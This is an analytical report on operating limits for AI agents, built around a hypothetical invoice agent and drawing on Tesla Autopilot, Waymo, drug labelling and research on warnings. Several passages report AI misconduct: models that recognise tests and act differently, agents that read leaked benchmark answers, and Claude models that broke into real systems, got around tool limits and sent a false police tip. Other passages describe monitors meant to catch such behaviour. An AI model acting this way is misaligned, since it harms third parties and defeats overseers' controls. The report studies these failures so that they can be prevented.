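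Most agents handled faults and changed formats well, but many did worse when only the wording changed. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA shows that the most accurate model, which solved 79% of the questions, solved about an eighth fewer when the researchers rephrased the instructions. The drop was largest on open-ended questions, where a slightly different reading can lead an agent to run a different search.

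The results on confidence matter for any envelope that relies on an agent to pass difficult cases to a person. Recent models are better calibrated, so when they report 80% confidence, they are right closer to 80% of the time. Telling successes from failures is a separate skill. The researchers measured it as the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. Models scored between 0.54 and 0.75 overall, and on GAIA the newer models were not noticeably better than the older ones. An agent could therefore accurately estimate that it will get a tenth of the month's invoices wrong and still be little help in identifying which ones.

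The researchers list most of the study's weaknesses. They used one software set-up per benchmark, and another might have given different results. They set the models' randomness to zero where they could, which may have made the models look more consistent. The sample of airline tasks is also small, because 24 of the original 50 turned out to contain errors. Even a perfect score on the remaining 26 would leave a failure rate of 11% possible. The newest model they tested came out in May 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The first version of the study also used a faulty formula that gave zero to every task with mixed results, so the consistency range of 30% to 75% in *New Paper*, the researchers' own summary by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, was too low.

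One passed run still does not establish a tested limit. By the zero-failure formula, a single success rules out only failure rates above 95%. Five successes on one task rule out rates above 45%, and only for that task as worded.

Rabanser and colleagues think that an agent acting alone where the stakes are high needs to succeed between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time before its unpredictability stops mattering. Demonstrating this would take about 3,000 to 300,000 independent runs without a failure. They concede that reliability is improving and that a straight line through their results would reach 100% in three years, but they doubt that progress will be linear because they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be about as hard as the one before.

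### Failures with no load to turn down

Derating works when people can measure the load, failures become rarer as the load falls, tests resemble use, and the product stays the same. AI systems only partly meet each condition.

Engineers who adapt reliability testing to AI have had to look for a stress that can take the place of voltage. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, propose reworded queries, injected errors, corrupted memory and planted malicious text. These are good ways to make a system fail in a laboratory, but most of them are useless as ratings, because a clerk can't limit an email's ambiguity to 60% of a tested level the way a capacitor's buyer can limit its voltage. Rabanser and colleagues make the more general point that reliability normally means the probability of working without failure for a given period under given conditions, and that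 for agents nobody has settled what counts as a failure, what mix of tasks to expect, or what the conditions are.

Even where a load exists, reducing it may not help. Lexin Zhou and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024) tested families of language models on tasks that people had ranked by difficulty. They found no level of difficulty, however low, at which a model could be trusted, and newer models had improved more on hard tasks than on easy ones. Those models are now very old, but Claude Opus 4.6 also occasionally failed METR's easiest tasks. The results on GAIA are more encouraging because every model was less accurate on the harder questions. Easier tasks are therefore safer on average, but a deployer cannot assume that an easy task is safe.

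Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, recommend giving high-stakes systems a margin by designing them for a wider range of conditions than people expect them to meet. They add that a system may not be able to detect when it is near the edge of that range, and that how to validate such a range is an open research question.

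When a deployer can't reduce a load, it can exclude whole categories of input instead. If the agent misreads invoices in an unusual script, the company can keep all such invoices away from the agent without knowing why it misreads them. This doesn't work when failures are spread thinly over every category, because the company would have to exclude everything. Software can also remove some variation at the source. If clerks choose "match this month's invoices" from a menu and the program sends the agent the same tested instruction each time, the clerks' wording no longer affects the agent. A menu doesn't help with text that the company doesn't write, such as suppliers' emails.

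### Attackers choose their cases

A confidence bound applies to cases drawn from the same mix as the test, and fraudsters don't choose their tricks that way. The invoice company found that two of 1,300 simulated frauds worked, and its bound of 0.5% is right for a fraudster who picks a trick at random. But a fraudster who discovers one of the two will send it again, perhaps to hundreds of companies that use the same model. Metal structures don't have this problem, because the load on a wing isn't chosen to exploit its weakest rivet.

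A larger margin is a poor defence here. The company could require an estimated risk of 1% instead of 3%, but the attacker has made the estimate irrelevant. Exclusion works better because, like Meta's Rule of Two, it doesn't depend on the attack rate.

Excluding an action also rules out all the legitimate work that depends on it, and usually leaves some of the danger. An agent that can only draft payments can still draft one to the wrong account, so excluding an attacker's easiest route may just shift the attack to the clerk who approves the drafts.

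### Tests that the system can recognise

A margin protects only if a part behaves the same in the product as on the test bench, which engineers assume it does. In the emissions scandal that broke in 2015, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised the pattern of a laboratory test and ran the full emission controls only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Halving the permitted emissions would not have protected anyone, because the test did not measure how the cars ran on the road.

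This can occur in a language model without anyone programming it in. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Recognising a test can change what a model does, though it need not. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests after researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising that it was being tested.

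Careless design makes tests easier to recognize. The Princeton team audited its own set-up and reports that the paths of files given to the agents contained the words "gaia-benchmark". The agents could also open the folder that held the correct answers, and in many cases they went straight to a website that had copied the answers. The researchers closed these gaps and reran the tests. A deployer that uses someone else's published score can't easily check for such leaks.

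Data from real use avoids the problem, since there is no test to recognise. The invoice company could have the agent process every real invoice alongside its clerks for six weeks, without acting on the agent's results, and compare the two. At 500 invoices a week it would have 3,000 cases, enough to support a claim of less than one failure in a thousand if the agent never failed. This also answers an objection that *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* raises to unlocking autonomy after a run of approvals. An operator who counts approved actions learns how often the agent fails under review, but needs to know how often it will fail without review.

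Field data can also mislead. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions when self-driving cars being tested in California left autonomous mode between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's rate per mile seemed to be falling by about 2% a month, but the events came in clusters, and after allowing for this, the analysts couldn't distinguish the trend from no change. They also warn that nobody can calculate a rate from a list of incidents without a record of how many miles or tasks it covers. Six weeks without incidents are also little evidence about fraud, or about an agent that behaves well while a clerk is comparing its work with hers.

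### Updates to the model and its surroundings

The rating applies to the agent the company tested. Lee and colleagues note that safety arguments in older industries depend on freezing the certified design, which is difficult when another company owns the model. Pan and colleagues treat test evidence as expiring when the model, its tools or the documents it consults change, and any change to the prompt or workflow means retesting whatever it could affect. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) says the deployer must estimate success rates again from new runs when the model changes, because they generally shift even if everything else stays the same. A model that is better on average still needs new runs, since it may fail on invoices that its predecessor got right.

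Moving an AI system to a new environment can weaken a margin as much as changing its model. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) states that a threshold calibrated in one environment can allow any amount of error in another, and that this can't be detected from the threshold itself. It recommends recalibrating in the new environment. The invoice company therefore can't adopt another firm's rating for the same agent if that firm has different suppliers.

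A company that has kept its test cases can retest every version by rerunning its 2,800 statements overnight, but it also needs a supply of fresh cases, which take clerks' time to prepare. If it reuses the same cases for every version, it is again choosing among many candidates on one set of data. When ten successive versions each fail 1% of the time, the chance that at least one falsely passes a 299-run test is again 40%. The test also becomes easier than real work each time somebody adjusts the prompt to fix a failed case.

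Retesting also depends on knowing that something has changed. Some developers let customers stay on a fixed version until it is retired. Others change a product without telling anyone, or send certain requests to a different model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.1. A company can catch large changes by running a small fixed set of cases every morning. With 59 cases a day, it will probably notice a jump in the failure rate to 5%, but it would usually miss a rise from 0.2% to 0.5%.

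### Which limits can carry a margin

A numeric margin is meaningful when software can count the load before the agent starts, the deployer's own tests show that failures rise with the load, and nobody gains by making the agent fail. Such loads include the number of lines in a statement, pages in a contract, or related tasks before a restart. A cap on payment size is also useful because lowering it reduces the loss from each failure by an amount anyone can calculate, though it may not change the failure rate.

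| Limit or failure | Numeric margin | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Lines in a statement, pages in a contract | Useful | Seldom needed |
| Number of related tasks before a restart | Useful | Seldom needed |
| Amount of a single payment | Limits the loss | Needed for the largest payments |
| Reading the open web with the power to pay | Meaningless | Works |
| Changing bank details on an emailed request | Meaningless | Works |
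| A category that the agent often gets wrong | Meaningless | Works once somebody has found the category |
| Sensitivity to a supplier's wording | No help | No help, unless the agent reads no emails |
| Rare errors spread over permitted tasks | No help | No help |
| Different behaviour outside tests | No help | Limits the damage only |
| An unannounced update | Covers small changes at best | Limits the damage only |

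Excluding a task makes sense when an opponent picks the input or when one mistake would do more harm than the task is worth. The company can justify these limits without a failure rate, which it could not measure well enough anyway. But it must not treat a good score on the permitted tasks as evidence for relaxing the limits.

The last four rows are more troubling because they concern work inside the envelope. The company can only look for such errors after they happen and limit the damage from each, by checking the output and using payments that it can reverse. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* warns that if a second AI system does the checking and runs on the same model as the agent, one fault can defeat both. Multiplying their failure rates would then greatly underestimate the chance that both fail. A simple program that compares every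 account number with the one on file won't make the same mistakes as the agent.

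## Are declared limits obeyed without enforcement?

A rated limit gives no protection when people or the system ignore it. The invoice company has rated its agent for statements of up to 50 lines, but a clerk facing a deadline can still submit an 80-line statement, and the agent will probably process it. The best public evidence on whether users respect such limits comes from cars, because for years Tesla sold a driver-assistance system whose manual stated limits that the car did not enforce.

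### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead, but the driver is supposed to watch the road throughout. On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla on Autopilot drove at 74 mph into the side of a truck turning across the road, killing the Tesla's driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) attributes the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention. It adds that Autopilot's design contributed by letting the car driver use it in ways the manufacturer had warned against.

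The manual stated that Autosteer was for highways where access is limited by entry and exit ramps. The limit was well chosen because the system could not reliably detect crossing traffic, which such highways seldom have. The highway near Williston had ordinary junctions, but the car's software classed it as a "preferred roadway" and would have allowed speeds of up to 90 mph there.

The NTSB distinguishes hard constraints, which the car enforces, from soft constraints, which are cautions in the manual or on the screen. The seat belt requirement was a hard constraint, because Autopilot would not start until the driver had fastened his belt, but the limit on road type was a soft one. The car also checked whether the driver was holding the wheel. In 37 minutes on Autopilot, it detected his hands for a total of 25 seconds and displayed seven warnings. Each time, he touched the wheel, which reset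 the warning sequence. Investigators could not tell whether he had ignored the manual or never read it.

In September 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers restrict their driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. The cars already had the satellite positioning and road data to do this. Tesla had by then made warnings appear sooner and begun locking drivers out of Autopilot after three warnings, but Autopilot still worked on any road with adequate lane markings. In March 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a truck crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, killing its driver in nearly the same way as the 2016 crash that had led to the recommendation.

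Tesla told the investigators that operational design domain (ODD) limits did not apply to a driver-assistance system, because the driver decides where its use is acceptable. This argument has some merit, since a driver can see things that a map leaves out. But the driver also has to know which features of a road matter to the software, and few people would guess that it could miss a truck crossing directly in front of them. Enforcement is also practical in a system that relies on a driver. Cadillac's Super Cruise, introduced in 2017, steered only on divided highways that the company had mapped.

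Enforcing the limit on where Autosteer could be used would not have prevented every crash. In March 2018 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a barrier on a freeway in Mountain View, California, where the manual allowed Autosteer. According to CollisionWeek (2020), the National Transportation Safety Board blamed the system's limitations, the driver's overreliance on it, and his distraction, probably by a game on his phone.

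The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road-safety regulator, opened its own investigation in August 2021. Fortune (2022) reported that by the following June, the agency had found people using Autopilot in areas where its capabilities are limited. Such use was the main factor in about a quarter of the 106 crashes the agency had closely examined by then.

For its final count, NHTSA (2024) reviewed 956 crashes and set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, the other vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot was off or irrelevant. In 211 of the remaining 467, the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off Autosteer, and in 145 it left a slippery road. The agency describes use on slippery roads as outside Tesla's recommendations, so at least some of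 these 145 crashes clearly involved a car operating beyond its declared limits. Foreseeable misuse apparently played a role in 13 fatal crashes, which killed 14 people.

Tesla recalled just over two million cars in December 2023, conceding that Autopilot's controls might be insufficient in some circumstances. Teslarati reported that the remedy, a software update, added checks on drivers who used Autosteer outside controlled-access highways and suspended Autosteer for those who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Drivers could still turn Autosteer on outside those highways. In April 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration closed its investigation and immediately opened another into whether the remedy worked. According to Quartz, it did so because updated cars had crashed and the agency had concerns from its own early tests. The agency also noted that part of the remedy was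 optional and that drivers could easily reverse it.

By June 2026 the agency was also investigating Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, in 3.2 million vehicles. Electrek reports that this inquiry covers nine crashes, one fatal, and concerns the system's failure to warn drivers when glare or fog blocks its cameras' view.

These figures show that many drivers exceeded a correct, published limit despite the manufacturer's warnings. They do not show what share of drivers followed the manual, because drivers who did so and arrived safely are not in the data. They also do not show whether Autopilot crashed more often per mile than people driving unaided.

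### Waymo's enforced domain

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, enforces its operational design domain (ODD) in software. According to its safety reports, a passenger cannot choose a destination outside the approved area, and the car will not plan a route through unapproved streets. If conditions change suddenly, as in a snowstorm, the car is designed to detect this and come to a safe stop.

Waymo widens the domain in stages. In January 2024 it began giving employees driverless rides on freeways around Phoenix, but kept public passengers on ordinary streets even when a freeway would have been quicker. It opened freeway trips to the public in November 2025, in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, starting with a limited group of riders. For 22 months, the public had a narrower limit than staff. The margin was a difference in kind, like the one on the invoice agent's autonomy,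 and passengers could not override it.

Enforcing a limit keeps a system where its operator believes it works, but the operator can be wrong. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin about twenty times, well inside their approved area, and the company recalled its software that December.

The comparison with Tesla is also somewhat unfair, because Waymo owns its cars and has no driver to leave the decision to. An AI developer that sells a model to thousands of firms is closer to Tesla's position. The invoice company is closer to Waymo's because it runs its own agent and controls the software around it, so it has less excuse for relying on a manual to keep the agent within its limits.

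### What off-label prescribing shows

In medicine, users may depart from the rating. American regulators approve a label listing the conditions a drug treats, but doctors may prescribe the drug for others. David Radley and colleagues (2006) estimated that 21% of the prescriptions for 160 common drugs in US doctors' offices in 2001, about 150 million, were "off-label". Nearly three-quarters of those had little or no scientific support. Samir Shah and colleagues (2007) found that 79% of patients discharged from 31 children's hospitals had received at least one drug off-label, often because nobody had tested the drug on children.

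Departing from a label sometimes works better than following it. Doctors long avoided giving beta blockers, which slow the heart, to patients with heart failure. In 1975 Finn Waagstein and colleagues in Gothenburg tried them on seven such patients, who improved. By 1999 large trials had shown that the drugs cut deaths by about a third, and they became standard treatment. Their adoption would probably have taken longer if pharmacists had been required to refuse every off-label prescription.

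The average departure is riskier, though. Tewodros Eguale and colleagues (2016) followed 46,000 adults in Quebec, where about 12% of prescriptions were off-label.

| Type of use | Harmful side effects per 10,000 patient-months |
|---|---|
| On-label | 12.5 |
| Off-label, with strong evidence | 13.2 |
| Off-label, without strong evidence | 21.7 |

Off-label use supported by strong evidence was about as safe as on-label use, but four-fifths of off-label prescriptions lacked that evidence, and these were riskier.

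A use can fall outside an envelope because it failed a test or because nobody tested it, and the case for enforcement is weaker when nobody tested it. A doctor who prescribes a drug off-label has also trained for years, can examine the patient, and is accountable for the result. The driver in the Williston crash had no comparable knowledge of the software. An accounts clerk falls between the two because she knows her suppliers but doesn't have the same knowledge of the agent.

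The invoice company could therefore allow exceptions to some limits but not others. For example, it might let the clerk run a 55-page contract when the limit is 40 pages, provided she checks the answer against the contract herself and records the result. After 299 such contracts without a mistake, the company could claim a failure rate below 1% for contracts like them and consider raising the limit. It should not let her make exceptions for changes to bank details, because one wrong exception could lose more money than all the useful ones save.

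### When "no internet access" was untrue

An AI agent may exceed a limit even when its users do nothing wrong, a problem that cars and drugs mostly don't have. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth case and assessed why the models had behaved as they did.

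In all four incidents, the model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given the model access to the open internet. The tests ran without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its products, which was reasonable only as long as the isolation held. Nothing in the tests raised an alarm when the isolation failed. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and Anthropic did not find the fourth incident, which happened in January, until August. Its final search covered roughly 481 million transcripts.

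Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. It had relied on the models being unable to reach the internet, but a sentence in the prompt could not ensure that. The sentence may even have made things worse by giving the models a reason to dismiss signs that the systems they had reached were real.

The models reacted differently to signs that they were attacking real systems. An internal research model eventually recognised this and stopped, but it usually carried on when Anthropic reran it from earlier points. Claude Mythos 5 continued despite considerable evidence, and in reruns it stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no sign that any model had goals beyond its assigned task or tried to hide what it had done.

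These incidents are weak evidence on whether models obey limits, because none of the prompts said which systems were off limits. Anthropic's later simulations of the situation are more informative, and they included a task whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models always stated first that they were in a simulation, which was true this time, so the rate in real use could be quite different. A task that can only be completed by breaking the rules is also an unusually hard test of obedience. Even so, 30% is far too high for a company to rely on a written limit alone.

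In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that models had submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached restricted data, exploited basic software flaws, and used outside services to get around a limit in one of their own tools. The company judged that these cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were significantly less severe than the earlier ones. In one case, a Claude model sent an anonymous false tip to the Philadelphia police during a test (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*).

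Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, says access will stay off until the company is confident that it can control its agents. It also reports that Anthropic admitted its alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as intended, is not yet sufficient for skills such as searching and using a computer. A drawback of the decision is that an agent tested offline may behave differently on the live web. But Anthropic had just seen instructions and partial restrictions fail, so it replaced them with a limit that does not depend on the model's judgement.

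### Four levels of enforcement

A deployer can enforce declared limits at four levels: written advice to users, instructions to the model, permissions outside the model, and detection followed by a safe fallback.

Written advice takes the least work to set up and can express any limit, including "use your judgement with new suppliers". It depends on a person handling the agent's tasks, and on that person reading the advice, remembering it and accepting the inconvenience. If an incoming email starts the agent automatically, nobody is there to follow the advice.

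An instruction to the model applies to every task, including those that start automatically. OpenAI's confirmation policy works through such instructions, and it sharply reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions without eliminating them. A fraudster's hidden text can also contradict the instruction, because the model receives both as text. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions, 25 of them with elements of both overreach and deception. The list does not give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many comparable tasks passed without incident, but it shows that an instruction is not a guarantee. Instructions are best for limits that no other software can express, such as "do not promise a supplier a payment date".

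Permissions enforced outside the model work whether or not the model cooperates. If the agent's account cannot write to the field that holds suppliers' bank details, the agent cannot change them, even if a persuasive email convinces it to try. Permissions can still fail if someone sets them wrongly, as in Anthropic's tests, or if the agent finds a route that the designers overlooked, as when models got around the limit in their own tool. The company can check for wrongly set permissions every morning by having a small program try to open an outside web page from the agent's environment and confirm that the attempt fails.

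The last level handles limits whose violation cannot be blocked in advance. Software watches for signs that the agent has left its envelope, then stops it, reduces its powers or calls a person. An envelope-constrained safety claim requires this reaction. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes such a monitor for the company's tests. When it detects an escape attempt or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

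The monitor should not depend on the agent's own account of events. When Anthropic tried several monitors on the three main incidents, its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reads the model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated.

| Limit on the invoice agent | Strongest level that can hold it | What can still get through |
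|---|---|---|
| Reads only the ledger and known suppliers' emails | Permission: no browser, and a filter on senders | A fraudster using a supplier's real mailbox |
| Pays only after a person approves | Permission: the bank requires the clerk's login | A bad payment that she approves without checking |
| Never changes bank details | Permission: no write access to those records | A draft payment with a different account number |
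| Statements up to 50 lines, contracts up to 40 pages | Permission: a program counts before the agent starts | A long statement that a clerk has split in two |
| Answers only queries about payment dates | Detection: a classifier sends other queries to a clerk | A dispute worded as a question about dates |
| No unfamiliar kinds of task | Detection, unreliably | Anything new that looks ordinary |

### Falling back safely

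Stopping is not always safe. When a driver ignored every warning, the 2016 version of Autopilot stopped the car in its lane with the hazard lights on. This is better than driving on with an unconscious driver, but the stopped car blocks traffic, and the NTSB expected later systems to leave the lane before stopping. An invoice agent that stops halfway through a payment run could leave some invoices paid but still marked as open, and the next run would pay them again. A safer fallback would finish recording any payment already sent, turn the rest into drafts, and give the clerk a list of both.

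Fallbacks that ask people for help can also overload them. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer. Some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion.

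The invoice company could have the same problem if its largest supplier changed its invoice layout and the monitor flagged 300 of that week's 500 invoices. A clerk limited to 50 careful checks a day would need six working days to clear them, and the next week's invoices would arrive before she had finished. The company should decide beforehand which payments may wait.

### Why unfamiliar tasks are hardest to detect

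Some limits are defined in terms that a machine can measure before anything goes wrong. A car can look up its road on a map, and a program can count pages. "A kind of task we have not tested" has no such measure. A request may use familiar words to ask for something new, such as an ordinary invoice with a note asking the company to offset it against a credit held by a sister firm. A routine invoice in an odd typeface, meanwhile, may look strange but be harmless.

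The agent is poorly equipped to detect the difference, because agents' stated confidence is only a moderately good guide to whether they have succeeded or failed. The Full Self-Driving investigation concerns a similar weakness, because glare blinds the same cameras that the car needs to detect that it should hand over control. A separate detector avoids some of this problem, but its designers have to set its sensitivity using examples of unfamiliar tasks, and they can only collect examples that somebody has already thought of.

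When untested kinds of task are rare, even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that 5 of the company's 500 weekly tasks are of an untested kind, and that a detector catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will refer about 29 tasks a week to the clerk, of which only 4 are unfamiliar, and it will miss one a week, or about 50 a year. A more sensitive detector would catch some of the missed tasks but send her more ordinary invoices.

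The company can avoid part of the problem by having software check for permitted invoices instead of strange ones. The agent would start only on an invoice with a valid order number, a known sender, a listed currency and a total that matches the order. A clerk would get the rest, including more harmless invoices than before, and she would have to approve each new kind before the agent could process it. The invoice with the note about a sister firm would still pass all four checks. The agent would then read the note, and the company would depend on the payment going only to the account on file.

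## How should limits be communicated to users?

Software can block an 80-line statement, but the clerk still has to know what to do with it. Other limits depend entirely on her, because no program can make her call a supplier before she changes its bank details. She will run into these limits on a busy day, long after she last read a manual.

### Cockpits and medicine boxes

Pilots read their speed limits off the same dial as their speed. These are the markings on the Cessna 172S, a common training aeroplane.

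| Marking | Speed in knots | What the pilot does |
|---|---|---|
| White arc | 40 to 85 | Extends the flaps fully only in this range |
| Green arc | 48 to 129 | Flies normally |
| Yellow arc | 129 to 163 | Flies this fast only in smooth air, and with caution |
| Red line | 163 | Never flies faster |

The markings on an airspeed indicator let the pilot see how close the needle is to a limit without having to remember the numbers. The yellow arc marks speeds that are allowed only in smooth air, a condition the pilot can check by feel. Placards serve the same purpose for controls that have no dial. One beside the flap lever gives the highest speed for each flap setting, and another at the fuel selector has the instruction to use both tanks for take-off and landing.

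A drug label contains a lot of information, so its order matters. Until 2006, American prescribing information opened with the drug's chemistry and pharmacology. The Food and Drug Administration then required half a page of highlights at the front and moved the sections doctors consult most to the beginning. If the drug has a boxed warning about its gravest risks, that comes first, followed by what the drug treats, how much to give and when not to give it. On medicines sold without a prescription, the "Drug Facts" panel groups warnings by what the buyer should do, under headings such as "Do not use" and "Stop use and ask a doctor if". Published limits for an AI system need an equivalent of that last heading, so that users know what to do when they reach a limit.

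### What makes people heed a warning

Researchers who study warnings usually treat compliance as a series of steps, all of which must succeed. A person has to notice the warning, understand it, believe it applies to them, and decide that following it is worth the effort.

Placement affects whether people notice a warning. Michael Wogalter and colleagues (1987) gave volunteers written instructions for a chemistry task and found that more followed a safety warning when it came before the instructions than when it came after. The same researchers put a warning on a broken door. Most people obeyed it when there was another door right beside it, but few did when the other door was farther away. For the invoice agent, "call the supplier" will work better if the supplier's number is on the screen than if the clerk has to search for it.

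People quickly start paying less attention to a warning when it is repeated. Bonnie Anderson and colleagues (2015) showed people computer security warnings in a brain scanner. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply from the second showing onwards, but it dropped less when the warning's appearance kept changing. A review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) found that doctors in hospitals overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were justified, because the alerts often concerned interactions that did not matter for the patient. But doctors who correctly dismiss many alerts are likely to pay less attention to the next one.

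A warning that appears on every answer, whatever the task, is therefore poorly placed to work. Most AI disclaimers are of this kind.

### General disclaimers on AI answers

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested ChatGPT's standard warning with 186 medical students. The students diagnosed three ambiguous cases. After each diagnosis, they read an argument for the other diagnosis, which they were told came from ChatGPT. Those who saw a prominent warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who did not. The trial was too small to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The students also gave the advice unusually little weight to begin with, so there was little trust for the warning to reduce.

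A larger experiment found that warnings can change people's opinions of a chatbot without changing its influence. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal dispute with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner stating only that the chatbot was AI made no detectable difference. Banners warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, a small effect. The warnings did not reliably make people less sure that they were in the right, or more willing to repair the relationship. Flattery may be harder to discount than a wrong invoice total, so the result applies only partly to workplace agents.

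Self-reports are a poor way to measure how disclaimers influence users. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) surveyed 52 people and found that a disclaimer's position had no significant effect on how much they said it influenced them. But participants rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer. A few took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more.

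*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reports some evidence that reminding people to verify an AI's advice helps them follow it more selectively. In the experiment, 400 people answered questions, read advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. The advice was wrong about half the time, and for some participants it always ended with a reminder to verify it. On logic questions, people without the reminder followed good advice 66% of the time and bad advice 56% of the time. With it, they followed good advice 71% of the time and bad advice 44%. When people estimated the number of objects in a photograph, the reminder had no significant effect on how selectively they followed advice. It did not significantly improve final accuracy on either task. Each person answered only four questions, which is too few to show whether people would start to ignore the reminder after seeing it many times.

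Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review such studies in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* and conclude that general warnings are among the easiest measures to deploy but have the weakest and most mixed effects. A company that adds "the agent can make mistakes" to every screen should not count on the warning for any protection.

### Confidence, doubt and known weak spots

A confidence rating at least varies from answer to answer. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer each, about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Those who saw a high confidence rating judged the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for those who saw a low one. After the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected trust. The researchers paired ratings with both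 right and wrong answers, so the experiment measures how much a rating sways people, not whether an accurate one helps them.

The eight people the researchers interviewed disagreed about what "85% confident" meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that a confident system had already checked its work. An envelope should therefore avoid bare percentages. "Two of 700 test statements had a mistake" is harder to misread than "99.7% reliable".

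*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also found no significant benefit from showing probabilities, although people who saw them recovered from 37.5% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 16.2% for people who saw written explanations. Its reported effect sizes imply only about 80 participants across four conditions, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

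Wording seems to matter too. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) tested 404 people on eight medical questions, with an AI search tool that answered half of the questions correctly.

| What people saw | Agreed with the AI | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% | 33.0% |
| Some answers with "I'm not sure, but…" | 74.8% | 72.8% | 47.8% |
| Some answers with "It's not clear, but…" | 77.6% | 67.9% | 40.1% |
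| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 64.7% |

First-person doubt from the AI significantly reduced people's agreement with it and raised their accuracy, while the smaller changes from impersonal doubt were not significant. Even with first-person doubt, people did much worse on questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. Doubt is also more useful when it accompanies wrong answers, and agents' confidence is a mediocre guide to which of their answers are wrong.

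The most useful message about operating limits may be one that names where the system fails. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), researchers told people about groups of cases on which a model did badly. Accuracy rose in two of three tasks, but not in classifying satellite images. Part of the gain came from people overriding the model where it was weak, and part from relying on it more everywhere else. A deployer would want both effects if the list of weak spots is reasonably complete. If it isn't, users will also rely more on the system in cases where it has weaknesses nobody has found.

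More recent evidence supports this, though the effect is modest. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, asked 418 people in Britain to judge an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. One group was first shown that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the AI's answer. This was the only one of five introductions that reliably affected how closely people's trust in individual predictions matched the AI's real performance. The set of cases people saw had a considerably larger effect than the introduction, but their judgement did not improve as they worked through the cases.

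Users may not discover on their own which tasks an AI system does badly. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) varied whether a tool failed on easy or hard tasks and found that this did not significantly change how much people relied on it. A clerk who has seen the agent make a few mistakes may still not know which invoices to keep from it.

### The decline of the medical disclaimer

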